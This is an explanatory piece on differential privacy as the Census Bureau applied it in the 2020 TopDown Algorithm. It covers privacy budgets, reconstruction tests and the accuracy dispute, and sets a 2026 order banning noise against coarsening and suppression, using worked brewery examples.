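Differential privacy is a condition on the method of publication. Whatever the data are, changing one record can alter the probability of any published result only by a limited factor. The condition applies to the method because no agency can remove each person's record in turn to test what its tables would disclose. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and applied it with a program called the TopDown Algorithm.

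### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry, together with Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, published the definition in 2006. It applies to methods whose output is partly random. Let M be such a method, and let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E).

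In the example of Ruth Hall, the imaginary Black woman of 68, x is the census with her real record, and x′ is the same census with her record replaced by that of a white woman of 68. E can be any set of publications, such as all those that would convince a reader that Ruth Hall is Black. Under the inequality, the Bureau is at most e^ε times as likely to publish something in E with her real record as with the substitute. Because x and x′ can be swapped, the limit applies in both directions.

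The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If it is zero, the output can't depend on anyone's record, so it is perfectly private but useless. At 0.1 the factor e^ε is 1.11, and at 0.5 it is 1.65. Suppose an attacker initially thinks Ruth Hall is equally likely to be Black or white. At an ε of 0.5, the publication can move those odds to at most 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%.

This limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the census and has unlimited computing power. In the example of the three residents, the agency could not have known that a newspaper would print the oldest one's age, but under differential privacy it doesn't need to, because the limit applies whatever else the attacker has learned.

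### Noise for a single count

To meet the definition, a publisher can add random noise to each statistic. The amount depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the most it can change when one record changes. Replacing one person's record changes the number of Black residents on a block by at most 1, so this count has a sensitivity of 1. If ages run from 0 to 125, the sum of the residents' ages has a sensitivity of 125.

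The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is

b = sensitivity / ε,

and the probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b). For one count at an ε of 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5, or 2. The probability that the noise exceeds 6 is e^(−3), about 5%, so it stays within 6 about 95% of the time.

An example shows why this satisfies the definition. Suppose the published figure is 5. If the true count is 4, the noise was 1, which has a probability proportional to e^(−1/2). If the true count is 3, the noise was 2, which has a probability proportional to e^(−2/2). The first probability is e^(1/2) times the second, the largest factor that an ε of 0.5 allows.

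The noise does not depend on the size of the count. A block with 3 Black residents would usually get a published figure between −3 and 9, from which a reader could learn almost nothing about any of them. The same noise would usually put the figure for a city with 3,000 Black residents between 2,994 and 3,006, a difference few users would notice.

### A budget for many tables

If each of two tables can shift the odds about a person by a factor of e^0.5, the two together can shift them by e^0.5 × e^0.5, or e^1. The epsilons add, so twenty such tables have a total ε of 10. To keep the total at 0.5, a publisher must give each of the twenty tables an ε of 0.025. The noise on a single count then has a scale of 40 and changes the count by no more than 120 about 95% of the time. The total is called a privacy-loss budget because the publisher has to decide how to divide it among the tables.

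The privacy loss from publishing a table depends on how many counts one person can affect. In a table with 63 categories of race, everyone belongs to exactly one category. Replacing one person's record with another therefore changes at most two counts, each by one, so the privacy loss for the whole table is twice that for a single count, not 63 times.

Adding up worst cases exaggerates the total loss, because the noise in hundreds of tables is very unlikely to help the attacker every time. The Bureau therefore used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that this variant measures the budget with a different number, ρ (rho), and suits Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The rhos of separate tables also add up. The variance of the noise is 1/(2ρ) for a single count, and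 1/ρ for each count in a table where everyone belongs to exactly one category. If a publisher splits a fixed ρ evenly among 100 tables, the typical error in each grows by a factor of 10, whereas splitting a fixed ε with Laplace noise would multiply it by 100.

The budget protects against the attacks described by the reconstruction theorems because it prevents a publisher from releasing a great many accurate statistics. Dinur and Nissim's attack on a million secret bits used 20 million counts with errors of no more than 10. If a publisher answers the same 20 million questions with a total ρ of 1, the noise on each answer has a variance of 10 million, so a typical error is about 3,200. Such attacks stop working when errors reach roughly the square root of the number of bits, which is 1,000 here. With the same ρ, answering more questions makes the errors larger.

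Differential privacy also limits the harm that reconstruction can do, with the limit set by the privacy budget. An attacker can still search for records that fit the noisy tables, but a calculation that uses only published figures cannot weaken the guarantee. For the same reason, the Bureau can publish its code and the amount of noise it added, and needs to keep only the random numbers secret. With swapping, it had to hide the details of the method.

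### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits what a publication reveals because of one person's record, but not what readers can learn about groups or infer without that record. Readers can still guess a resident's race from the race of their neighbours, as Francis did with noisy tables.

Differential privacy gives much weaker protection to a fact that a family shares than to a fact about one member. If all five members of a household are Black, changing one record still leaves four that indicate the family's race. Changing all five takes five steps, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so the limit for the whole household is e^(5ε). At an ε of 0.5, that limit is about 12, compared with 1.65 for one person.

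The definition also protects records, which are not quite the same as people's answers. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, point out that the 2020 guarantee applies to the records after the Bureau filled in missing answers. If the Bureau used one person's answers to fill in a neighbour's, those answers affected two records, but the stated limit on privacy loss is for one record.

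### From the nation down to the block

The TopDown Algorithm starts from the Census Edited File, without any swapping. It was first used to produce the redistricting data, the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. These tables classify each person by race (63 categories), ethnicity (two), whether they are 18 or over, and whether they live in a household or one of seven kinds of group quarters, such as prisons and student housing. That gives 63 × 2 × 2 × 8, or 2,016, combinations. The program has to produce a count for each combination in each of the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents, which comes to nearly 12 billion numbers, most of them zero.

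It first adds noise to counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. *Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,603 noisy counts for each area, ranging from the total population to a separate count for each of the 2,016 descriptions.

These noisy counts can't serve as official tables. Some are negative, and a county's tracts don't add up to the county. The Bureau's tabulation software also needs a file with one record per person, which can't contain half a person or minus two people. The second phase therefore adjusts the figures, working downward:

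1. For the nation, the program finds the non-negative numbers that come closest to the noisy national counts, giving more weight to counts with less noise. It then rounds these to nearby whole numbers.
2. It fixes the national figures and does the same for the states, with the added condition that the states must sum to the nation.
3. It fixes the state figures and repeats the procedure for the counties within each state, then for tracts, block groups and blocks.

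At the end, the algorithm writes one artificial record for each person counted, and the Bureau makes its tables from these records. Solving for every block in the country at once would have been better, but Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues say the problem is several orders of magnitude too large for current computers.

The order of the steps makes figures for large areas more accurate than sums of noisy block counts would be. It also makes figures for some areas less accurate, because many places that people care about do not belong to any of the six geographic levels. The Navajo Nation covers parts of many counties in three states, and its figures would have been sums and differences of many noisy counts. The Bureau therefore gave tribal areas their own branch below the national level, and regrouped blocks inside the program so that towns and cities could be assembled from fewer pieces.

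The Bureau published three kinds of figures without adding noise: the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of homes on each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters on each block. It kept the state totals exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It already shares the other two with local governments, which help it update its address list. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people living in those homes and group quarters.

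### How the adjustment creates bias

Random noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the rule against negative counts upsets this balance. Suppose all 100 residents of a block group live on one of its five blocks, and the other four blocks have only vacant homes. The program has already fixed the block group's total at 100.

| Block | True population | Noisy count | After adjustment |
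|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The noisy counts happen to add up to the right total, but two of them are negative. Replacing them with the nearest non-negative numbers that add up to 100 moves one resident from the populated block to an empty one. An empty block can only gain people, and because the total is fixed, any people it gains must come from a populated block.

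Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues ran the final redistricting settings on the 2010 data and found that blocks with homes but no residents gained 2.7 people on average. Blocks with one to nine residents gained people more often than they lost them, and larger blocks were slightly underestimated on average. The bias comes from ruling out negative counts, not from differential privacy itself, since the noisy counts are unbiased. Any method that can turn a zero into a positive number but never into a negative one will have the same problem.

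### The published budgets

For the redistricting data, the Bureau used a total ρ of 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing. It announced this as an ε of 19.61. The later, more detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which replaced the main 2010 release, had a ρ of 4.9622.

The Bureau raised the budget considerably while it was developing the system. In a trial version in April 2021, the ρ for people was 1.05. Users wanted more accuracy for counties and tracts, and the final version spent the budget quite differently:

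| Level | Share of budget, April 2021 | Share of budget, final |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% |

The total privacy-loss budget more than doubled from the trial to the final version, but the amount allocated to blocks fell from about 0.53 to 0.10. The final version therefore protected a person's block better, even though its overall guarantee was weaker.

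Because blocks received so little of the privacy-loss budget, the published settings imply that the noise added directly to a block's total population had a standard deviation of about 89, more than the number of people on most blocks. But the adjusted totals were off by only 4.85 people on average in the run on 2010 data. Most of this accuracy comes from the higher geographic levels. If the program has already set the count of people fitting a certain description to zero in a block group, the count must also be zero in each of its blocks, and this rules out most of the 2,016 descriptions.

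Converting ρ to ε requires one more number, δ (delta), which goes on the right-hand side of the inequality:

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

δ is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. Each value of ρ corresponds to a curve of pairs of ε and δ, in which a smaller δ comes with a larger ε. The Bureau quoted ε at a δ of one in ten billion. At that δ, *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) gives 26.34 as an illustrative ε for the later file.

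An ε of 26.34 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 275 billion. This guarantee is close to worthless to an individual, since even odds could become near certainty without violating it. Muralidhar and Ruggles cite Dwork's suggestion that ε should be something like 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1, and McSherry's view that anything much bigger than one isn't very reassuring. They put the Bureau's final ε at 39.91, which gives a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. This factor is an upper limit on how much one record can change the probability of a result, and the actual change may be far smaller, so they are wrong to read it as the odds that a disclosure will occur. But they are right that an ε this size offers little assurance by itself.

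The guarantee looks less empty if we ask how often an attacker would be right, although it still allows a very well-informed attacker to be right most of the time. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record, has narrowed the last person's down to two equally likely candidates, and sees all the noisy counts. If we treat the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise, the attacker can pick the right candidate at most about 87% of the time with the redistricting budget for people, and 94% with the budget for the later file. No real attacker knows 330 million other records, and the calculation assumes that the two candidates differ in every table, including in where they live.

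Su and colleagues show that the Bureau's accounting slightly understates the protection. The published ρ is an upper limit on the privacy loss, and nobody had calculated the exact loss under the Bureau's actual settings. Replacing a person with someone on another block changes up to 160 noisy counts, 80 for each block and the areas that contain it, and the noise differs between counts. Across the country, the Bureau divided the budget among these counts in 43 different ways, which makes 946 pairs to check. An earlier method needed about 1,000 hours of processor time for each pair, and the new method takes about half an hour.

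They find that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25% and still kept the guarantee it announced. A typical error in the noisy counts would then have been about 8% to 13% smaller. This would have helped data users, but ε would still be far above one.

### Why a smaller budget can protect less

The Bureau's privacy-loss budgets do not account for the figures it kept exact. Under the usual definition of differential privacy, publishing even one exact figure computed from the records makes the privacy loss infinite. Bailie and colleagues therefore compare only databases that agree on all the exact figures. They prove that the TopDown Algorithm satisfies the Bureau's version of differential privacy in this restricted sense.

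They then prove a similar result for swapping, which many people had assumed to have no formal guarantee. A method that resembles the 2010 swapping satisfies the original definition, as long as we again compare only databases that agree on everything the method leaves exact. If the Bureau had used this method in 2020, the nominal privacy budget would have been smaller than it actually was.

This doesn't mean that swapping protects people better, because it leaves far more figures exact, including every block's population, and its guarantee doesn't protect the figures it takes as given. Bailie and colleagues warn against comparing budgets without also comparing which figures are exact, and they know of few tools for weighing the two against each other. The swapping method actually used in 2010 also differs from theirs in several ways. Finding out which method protects people better in practice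 requires testing attacks against both.

### The Bureau's test on 2010 data

Abowd and colleagues applied the final settings for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File to the original 2010 census answers, made the same tables as before, and repeated their reconstruction and matching. They also tried two new rounds of swapping, one that moved 5% of housing units and one that moved 50%.

The most telling results are for the 3.36 million people whom the original attack had exposed most clearly, those unlike their neighbours and alone on the block in their sex and age group. With the outside file taken from the census, the results were:

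| Protection | Matched to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Precision | Correct, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2010 swapping | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% | 68% |
| 5% of units swapped | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% | 92% |
| 50% of units swapped | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% | 47% |
| 2020 system | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% | 4% |

Under the 2020 system, an attacker who guessed the race and ethnicity of one of these people would be wrong almost four times in five. One statistical baseline, guessing in proportion to the block's totals, was right 20.2% of the time, so the attack had lost nearly all its advantage. With the commercial file, the attack's precision was 21.7% under the 2020 system and 76.4% when half of all units were swapped.

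After the Bureau swapped half the country's households, an attacker could still be right three times in four. The other half had not moved, and the attack correctly identified about that share of the group (47%, last column). When a household did move, the attacker usually found nobody of the right sex and age group on the block and made no claim. The attacker made a mistake only when the incoming household happened to include such a person. Noise, by contrast, changes how many people of each sex and age the block appears to have, so most of the group no longer had a matching record, and most of the matches that remained were false.

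The effect was strongest on small blocks, where people are most exposed. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, 74% of the records reconstructed from the real 2010 tables matched an original answer. That share fell to 53% with the heavy swapping and 8% with the 2020 system. On blocks with 1,000 or more residents, about 76% of the reconstructed records matched under either method.

The 2020 system also removes the contradiction between the rules for tables and the rules for records. About 37% of the artificial records behind the new tables matched the original answers, about the same share as for records reconstructed from the tables. The Bureau could therefore publish tables and records under the same rules.

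The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping because the experimental versions, unlike the real 2010 swapping, did not single out small blocks. That is why the 5% version protected the exposed group less. A heavy swap aimed at the most exposed people might have done better than 76%, but the published results don't include one. It would have to be very heavy because anyone not swapped remains exposed. Abowd and colleagues report that swapping half of all units made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did.

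### The dispute over accuracy

The Bureau released trial versions of the new tables, based on 2010 data, from October 2019 onward, and many users disliked them. Some of the sharpest criticism concerned redistricting. In a 2021 paper in *Science Advances*, Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues concluded from trial data that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, and that the errors could make it harder to draw districts with equal populations. They could also still predict individual voters' race by combining the protected data with voters' names.

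The Bureau's researchers reject the last point as evidence of a privacy failure. Abowd and colleagues say that Kenny and colleagues did not separate inferences that depend on a person's own record from those that depend on the neighbourhood. This reply is fair, since differential privacy is not designed to prevent the second kind, but it doesn't address the complaint about undercounting.

The final version was more accurate on that point than the trials, partly because the Bureau used more of its privacy budget. For areas with at least 500 people, the Bureau wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. In tests on 2010 data, Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues found that the final settings met this target for towns and similar places with as few as 200 to 249 people, and for block groups with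 450 to 499. They also checked 73 redistricting cases supplied by the Justice Department and found the data reliable for all of them. In districts where a minority group made up close to half the population, the count changed by only a few people and was as likely to go up as down.

Outside researchers came to a similar view of the larger districts. *Census TopDown* (2022) tested the program and a simplified version of it, mainly on Texas records reconstructed from the 2010 tables. It found reassuring evidence that mapmakers could still balance district populations and detect racially polarised voting. (The confidential records were not available to outsiders, so the study needed a reconstruction to test the defence against reconstruction.)

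Much of the disagreement comes down to the size of the area. Average errors in total population, from the run of the final redistricting settings on 2010 data, were:

| Area | Average error in total population (people) |
|---|---|
| State | 0 |
| County | 1.75 |
| Tract | 1.94 |
| Block group | 16.0 |
| Block | 4.85 |

Counts for block groups are less accurate than counts for tracts because the program uses its own groupings of blocks instead of the official ones. An error of five people makes the count for a block of eight nearly useless, while an error of two in a county of 50,000 does not matter. The 2010 tables had no such errors in block totals because swapping did not change them. Counts of small racial groups can also be far off in areas where the total is nearly right. Ghazi and colleagues note that other researchers have raised concerns about death rates by race and about counties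 with few people.

Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the 2020 data offer "neither privacy nor accuracy". They point out that the Bureau at first promised to keep the numbers of adults and children exact for every block, then kept only the state totals exact. They also list impossible results, including blocks with children but no adults, blocks with residents but no households, and blocks with households but no residents. In a 2024 article, *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles argued at length that the programme had failed.

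Most of these oddities arise because the program handles people and homes separately. Replacing one person barely changes a count of people but can change the make-up of a whole household, so statistics that link people to households need much more noise. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues therefore warned users not to calculate the average household size of a sparsely populated area by dividing its household population by its occupied homes. Muralidhar and Ruggles report that the Bureau has also advised against relying on figures for single blocks.

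The Bureau's main defence is that users can at least measure the error. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023) describes how the Bureau released the program's code, settings and noisy counts, and can calculate margins of error from them. For 2010 it published no estimate of the error from swapping, so researchers generally treated the tables as if swapping had not affected them. Censuses also miss some people and count others twice. The 2010 figures therefore shouldn't be treated as the truth, but knowing this doesn't help a county official who needs to know how many children live in a village.

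The claim that the data offer no privacy is harder to defend, because it rests on the large ε, which shows only that the formal guarantee is weak. In the Bureau's test, an attacker using the protected data did about as well as guessing against the people whom the 2010 tables exposed most. The claim that the data offer no accuracy is close to true for single blocks but too sweeping for counties and large districts.

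### Better estimates from the same noise

Some of the inaccuracy came from the adjustment, not the noise. The TopDown Algorithm estimates a county's count from the noisy counts for the county and the figures already fixed for the state. It does not use the noisy counts for the tracts inside the county, although their sum is a second, independent estimate of the county's count.

Suppose a county's noisy count has an error variance of 4 and the sum of its tracts' noisy counts has a variance of 12. A weighted average that gives the county count three-quarters of the weight and the tract sum one-quarter has a variance of 3, smaller than either. Ghazi and colleagues at Google built BlueDown, a program that combines counts this way throughout the country. It first works up from the blocks, merging each area's noisy counts with those of the smaller areas inside it. It then works down, much as the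 Bureau's program does, to turn the figures into consistent, non-negative whole numbers. Because the Bureau added noise to all 63 racial categories in the same way, BlueDown can store a table of 2,016 by 2,016 numbers as two tables of 32 by 32. Without this shortcut, the calculation would be too large.

The researchers had no access to the confidential file, so they treated the Bureau's published 2020 records as the truth, added fresh noise to them ten times and ran both programs. BlueDown reduced the error in counts by race by 21% to 36% for counties and 12% to 16% for tracts. For most types of group quarters, it reduced the error by 32% to 61% at the county, tract and block-group levels. It also reduced the tendency to overestimate the smallest counties and tracts and underestimate the largest. The gains on the confidential data may differ somewhat because the published records are an output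 of the Bureau's program, but the Bureau uses the same kind of simulation to calculate its own margins of error.

BlueDown uses only the noisy counts and other public information, so it causes no additional privacy loss. The Bureau could use it to improve the 2020 tables even though the Commerce Department has since banned noise in new ones. Critics were right that the 2020 data were less accurate than they needed to be, but better processing of the same noisy counts can remove some of the error.

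An attacker can use better arithmetic too. The formal guarantee allows for this, but the Bureau's finding of 22% precision does not, because its simulated attacker worked from the finished tables and records, not from the noisy counts. The danger is probably small for now, since BlueDown's gains were only 0.5% to 7% for block groups and very small for the number of people in ordinary households on single blocks, where an attacker would have to look for a particular person.

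## Coarsening, suppression and the 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau had intended to use noise again in 2030. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes a working group that compared ten ways to protect the total population of each block, including suppression, rounding, swapping and synthetic data. The group agreed that noise with a formal guarantee best met its seven principles, which included being able to track cumulative risk. The Bureau adopted noise for block totals and left most other decisions for later. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, banned noise altogether, so the 2030 tables will have to rely on older methods.

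### What the order allows

Department Administrative Order 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. It covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) gives the text, which ranks three kinds of disclosure avoidance:

1. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. It is the preferred method for every product.
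2. Suppression means leaving values out. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening "would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of a product.
3. Noise infusion means adding random values to entries in a dataset. The agencies may not use it at all.

The order does not relax the confidentiality rules. No one may interpret it in a way that conflicts with a statute, so Section 9 of the Census Act still forbids publishing anything from which a reader could identify a person's answers. The directors of both agencies must also check which laws apply to each product before they publish it.

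The ban covers more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so the Bureau has lost swapping, its main protection from 1990 to 2010, as well as differential privacy, which it used in 2020. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that Michael Lachanski, a deputy director at the Bureau, told statisticians in Boston that August that swapping changes the values of protected records and that the academic literature had long classed it as noise. Staff may still use synthetic data to fill gaps in a survey or to test computer code, but not as the final protection for a published product.

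The ban still allows one random method, probabilistic rounding. An agency that rounds to multiples of 10 might turn a count of 4 into 10 with a probability of 40% and into 0 with a probability of 60%. The errors average out over many counts, which they don't with ordinary rounding. The Bureau classes this method as coarsening, although in this example it adds 6 or subtracts 4 at random, which is very close to the order's definition of noise. Hart reports that a Bureau committee must approve each use and that the Bureau has ruled the method out for the 2030 census.

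### Five totals for four firms

Grouping people or firms in published figures can fail to hide their individual answers. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that many other researchers in the field also signed, illustrates this with breweries. The example builds on one by Nathan Goldschlag, inspired by County Business Patterns, a Census Bureau series on business activity by industry and place. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery employees reveals that firm's answer. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the other's. If the agency withholds the figure to protect the firms' answers, someone thinking of opening a brewery learns nothing about the market.

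Dwork adds a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose that the firms have these numbers of employees:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| County | 20 | 14 | 34 |

The agency can't publish the four figures for single firms, so it publishes totals that each cover two firms. Beer-related businesses have 17 employees in North Bend and 17 in South Bend. Across the county, brewing has 20 employees and bottling has 14.

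Call the number of employees at the North Bend brewery x. The first three totals then give the other firms:

- North Bend bottler: 17 − x
- South Bend brewery: 20 − x
- South Bend bottler: 17 − (20 − x), or x − 3

The bottling total adds no information, because 17 − x and x − 3 add up to 14 whatever x is. If each firm has at least one employee, x can be any whole number from 4 to 16, so there are 13 solutions.

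In Dwork's example, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are also publicly owned. Suppose the agency publishes the total number of employees at the county's publicly owned beer businesses, which is 21. Then x + (x − 3) = 21, so x is 12, and the four firms must have 12, 5, 8 and 9 employees. The agency has disclosed every firm's answer even though it published only grouped totals, the form preferred under the order.

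An owner doesn't need the fifth total. The North Bend bottler knows that 17 − x is 5, so it can work out the other three firms' figures from the first three totals.

The example shows that grouping each figure separately is not enough, but coarsening can still prevent reconstruction if the agency publishes few enough figures and checks what they reveal together. If it published only the county total of 34, there would be 5,456 ways to divide the employees among the four firms, and even an owner would learn little about any one competitor. Readers would, however, lose the figures for each town and industry.

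### Rounding

The agency could also round the five totals. To the nearest 5, they become 15, 15, 20, 15 and 20. A reader who knows the rule can tell that 15 stands for something between 13 and 17, and 20 for something between 18 and 22. Fifty solutions now fit instead of one, but they are all much alike:

| Firm | True number of employees | Range across all 50 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend brewery | 12 | 10 to 13 |
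| North Bend bottler | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| South Bend brewery | 8 | 5 to 10 |
| South Bend bottler | 9 | 7 to 10 |

A competitor would probably find these ranges nearly as useful as the exact numbers. They are also narrower than the ranges from the first four exact totals, which left the North Bend brewery anywhere between 4 and 16, so withholding the fifth total protected that firm better than rounding all five.

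Dinur and Nissim's theorems apply to rounded figures too. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a count by at most 2, so a publisher that releases enough rounded counts of the right kind exposes its database. A privacy-loss budget would force the publisher to make each figure less accurate as it released more of them, but a rule to round everything to the nearest 5 stays the same however many figures the publisher releases.

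Rounding can also be less accurate than noise for anyone who adds figures together. Suppose a fire district covers 100 blocks with four children each. If the agency rounds each block's count to the nearest 10, every block shows zero children, and the district's total is zero instead of 400. If the agency instead added independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each count, the errors would partly cancel and the district's total would typically be off by about 40. The 2020 system gave up some of this advantage when it removed negative counts. The agency could publish a separately rounded total for every county and town, but it can't anticipate every area that someone will want to add up.

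*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), says that the order does not guarantee more accurate data and that older methods such as rounding are often less accurate than the ones it bans. How the methods compare depends on how people use the figures, as the fire district example shows. A reader who wants the population of one large town would hardly notice rounding.

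### Why one blank cell is not enough

Suppression leaves the other figures exact, which makes a blank easy to fill in. Suppose the agency publishes the whole table of breweries and bottlers except the figure for the North Bend bottler. A reader can subtract the brewery figure of 12 from North Bend's total of 17 and get the missing 5.

To stop this, the agency has to leave out a second figure in the same row, such as the North Bend brewery's 12. But the brewery column still shows 8 for South Bend and 20 for the county, so the reader can subtract to recover the 12 and then the 5. Every row and column with a blank therefore needs at least a second blank. The smallest pattern that works has four blanks at the corners of a rectangle. One hides the number the agency meant to protect, and the other three are complementary suppressions. In this small table, the four blanks remove all the figures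 for individual firms.

Four blanks may still be too few. Suppose another county has these figures, and the agency blanks all four inner cells but publishes the totals:

| | Industry A | Industry B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Second town | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| County | 140 | 5 | 145 |

Industry B has only five employees in the county, so between zero and five of them work in the first town, and Industry A has between 38 and 43 employees there. If the 40 employees all work for a single firm, the blanks hide very little about its size. The agency has to choose complementary blanks that leave a wide range of possible values, then check every other table that includes the same firms, because one more total can turn a range into an exact answer, as the total for publicly owned businesses did.

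These problems are worse in block tables, where many cells count only one person. Withholding all the tables for blocks with seven or fewer residents would remove about a quarter of inhabited blocks. If only one block in a larger area were missing, a reader could work out its counts by subtracting the other blocks from the area's total, so the agency would also have to withhold a block that was safe to publish by itself, a step called complementary suppression.

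Suppression can still prevent much reconstruction. Liu and colleagues singled out far fewer households after removing the smallest counts from their tables, which suggests that withholding such counts could protect most households. But they removed those counts completely, and a real agency would have to ensure that no one could recover them from the remaining figures.

Suppression can remove most of a detailed product. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* quotes Lars Vilhuber, an economist who helped create the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census Bureau series on local employment. He says the team considered suppression when it designed the series, and in a simulation the method left about 10% of what the Bureau now publishes. This is one designer's approximate figure for an unusually detailed product, so it doesn't tell us how much of the census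 could still be published. But it comes from a test on the product itself, and few other predictions about the order have comparable evidence.

### The case for accuracy and trust

The Department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information. In describing the order, the Bureau said noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. George Cook, the acting director, told the Boston meeting that the order was "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau would publish more or less what it collects.

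Part of this case is that coarsening and suppression are visible, since anyone who finds a blank or an age range knows that information is missing. A swapped household leaves no such sign. This is a good argument against swapping, but a weaker one against the 2020 system, because users can at least measure its error.

Officials also argue that policymakers should decide how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality. Michael Hawes, who chaired the Boston session, called this balance "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of data in policy, agrees. He adds that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. He has a point, since the Bureau could not have derived its choice of 2.63 for ρ from a theorem.

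But Hart also says that, once officials have set the priorities, the agency's technical staff should decide how to carry them out. The order goes beyond setting priorities by banning a whole class of methods, even where one of them would give more accurate figures at the same level of protection. The Department could have set a target for accuracy and let the Bureau find the best way to meet it. APDU similarly agrees that putting accuracy first is legitimate but does not accept that this justifies restricting the methods.

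Steven Ruggles, a demographer and longtime critic of the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, gives the ban some indirect support. In The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), he calls the claim that swapping left people open to reidentification "laughably exaggerated". If he is right, the Bureau could drop noise without exposing many people. The article also reports his view that the Bureau added so little noise that the 2020 data were "virtually unaffected". That view is hard to reconcile with his and Muralidhar's earlier conclusion that the data offered neither privacy nor accuracy. It also weakens the main argument for the ban, because removing noise that barely affected the data can't make them much more accurate.

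### The case on law and lost detail

Dwork and the other signatories argue that the order is incompatible with the Bureau's duty both to protect answers and to publish useful statistics. They expect less useful data, weaker protection or both. They point out that agencies began adding noise because users wanted more local detail than the older methods could safely provide. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators have used noise since 2002, and OnTheMap, a tool that shows where people live and work, has used differential privacy since 2008. A week after the order, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines made the same argument in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. He argues that taking away tools doesn't remove the trade-off between usefulness and protection.

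The order can't override the Census Act, so it does not by itself make anyone's answers less confidential. Hart reports that the Bureau has not changed its interpretation of the law and still considers the reconstruction and reidentification of individual answers unacceptable. If the Bureau acts on this view, it will have to publish less. Protection would weaken only if the Bureau published tables it wrongly believed were safe, or came under pressure to keep detail that coarsening can't protect. The 2010 tables show that the first can happen, because the Bureau approved them under rules that assumed aggregation was enough.

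Hawes told the same meeting that there would be unavoidable consequences. The Bureau acknowledges in its guidance that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, where the risks to confidentiality are highest. John Quinterno, North Carolina's liaison with the Bureau, illustrates the possible local effects in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, noting that 59% of the state's incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures may be difficult to publish. Officials could apply to see confidential data in a secure research centre, but APDU considers this too costly and slow for many rural communities.

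The effects differ a good deal between products. Those below come from the Bureau's guidance and Hart's report:

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Tables already published | None |
| Most economic indicators | None, because they already rely on suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for an alternative to noise |
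| Employment data from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until about a dozen states revise their agreements with the Bureau |
| American Community Survey, the large yearly household survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| 2030 census | New methods, with a trial release in 2027 |

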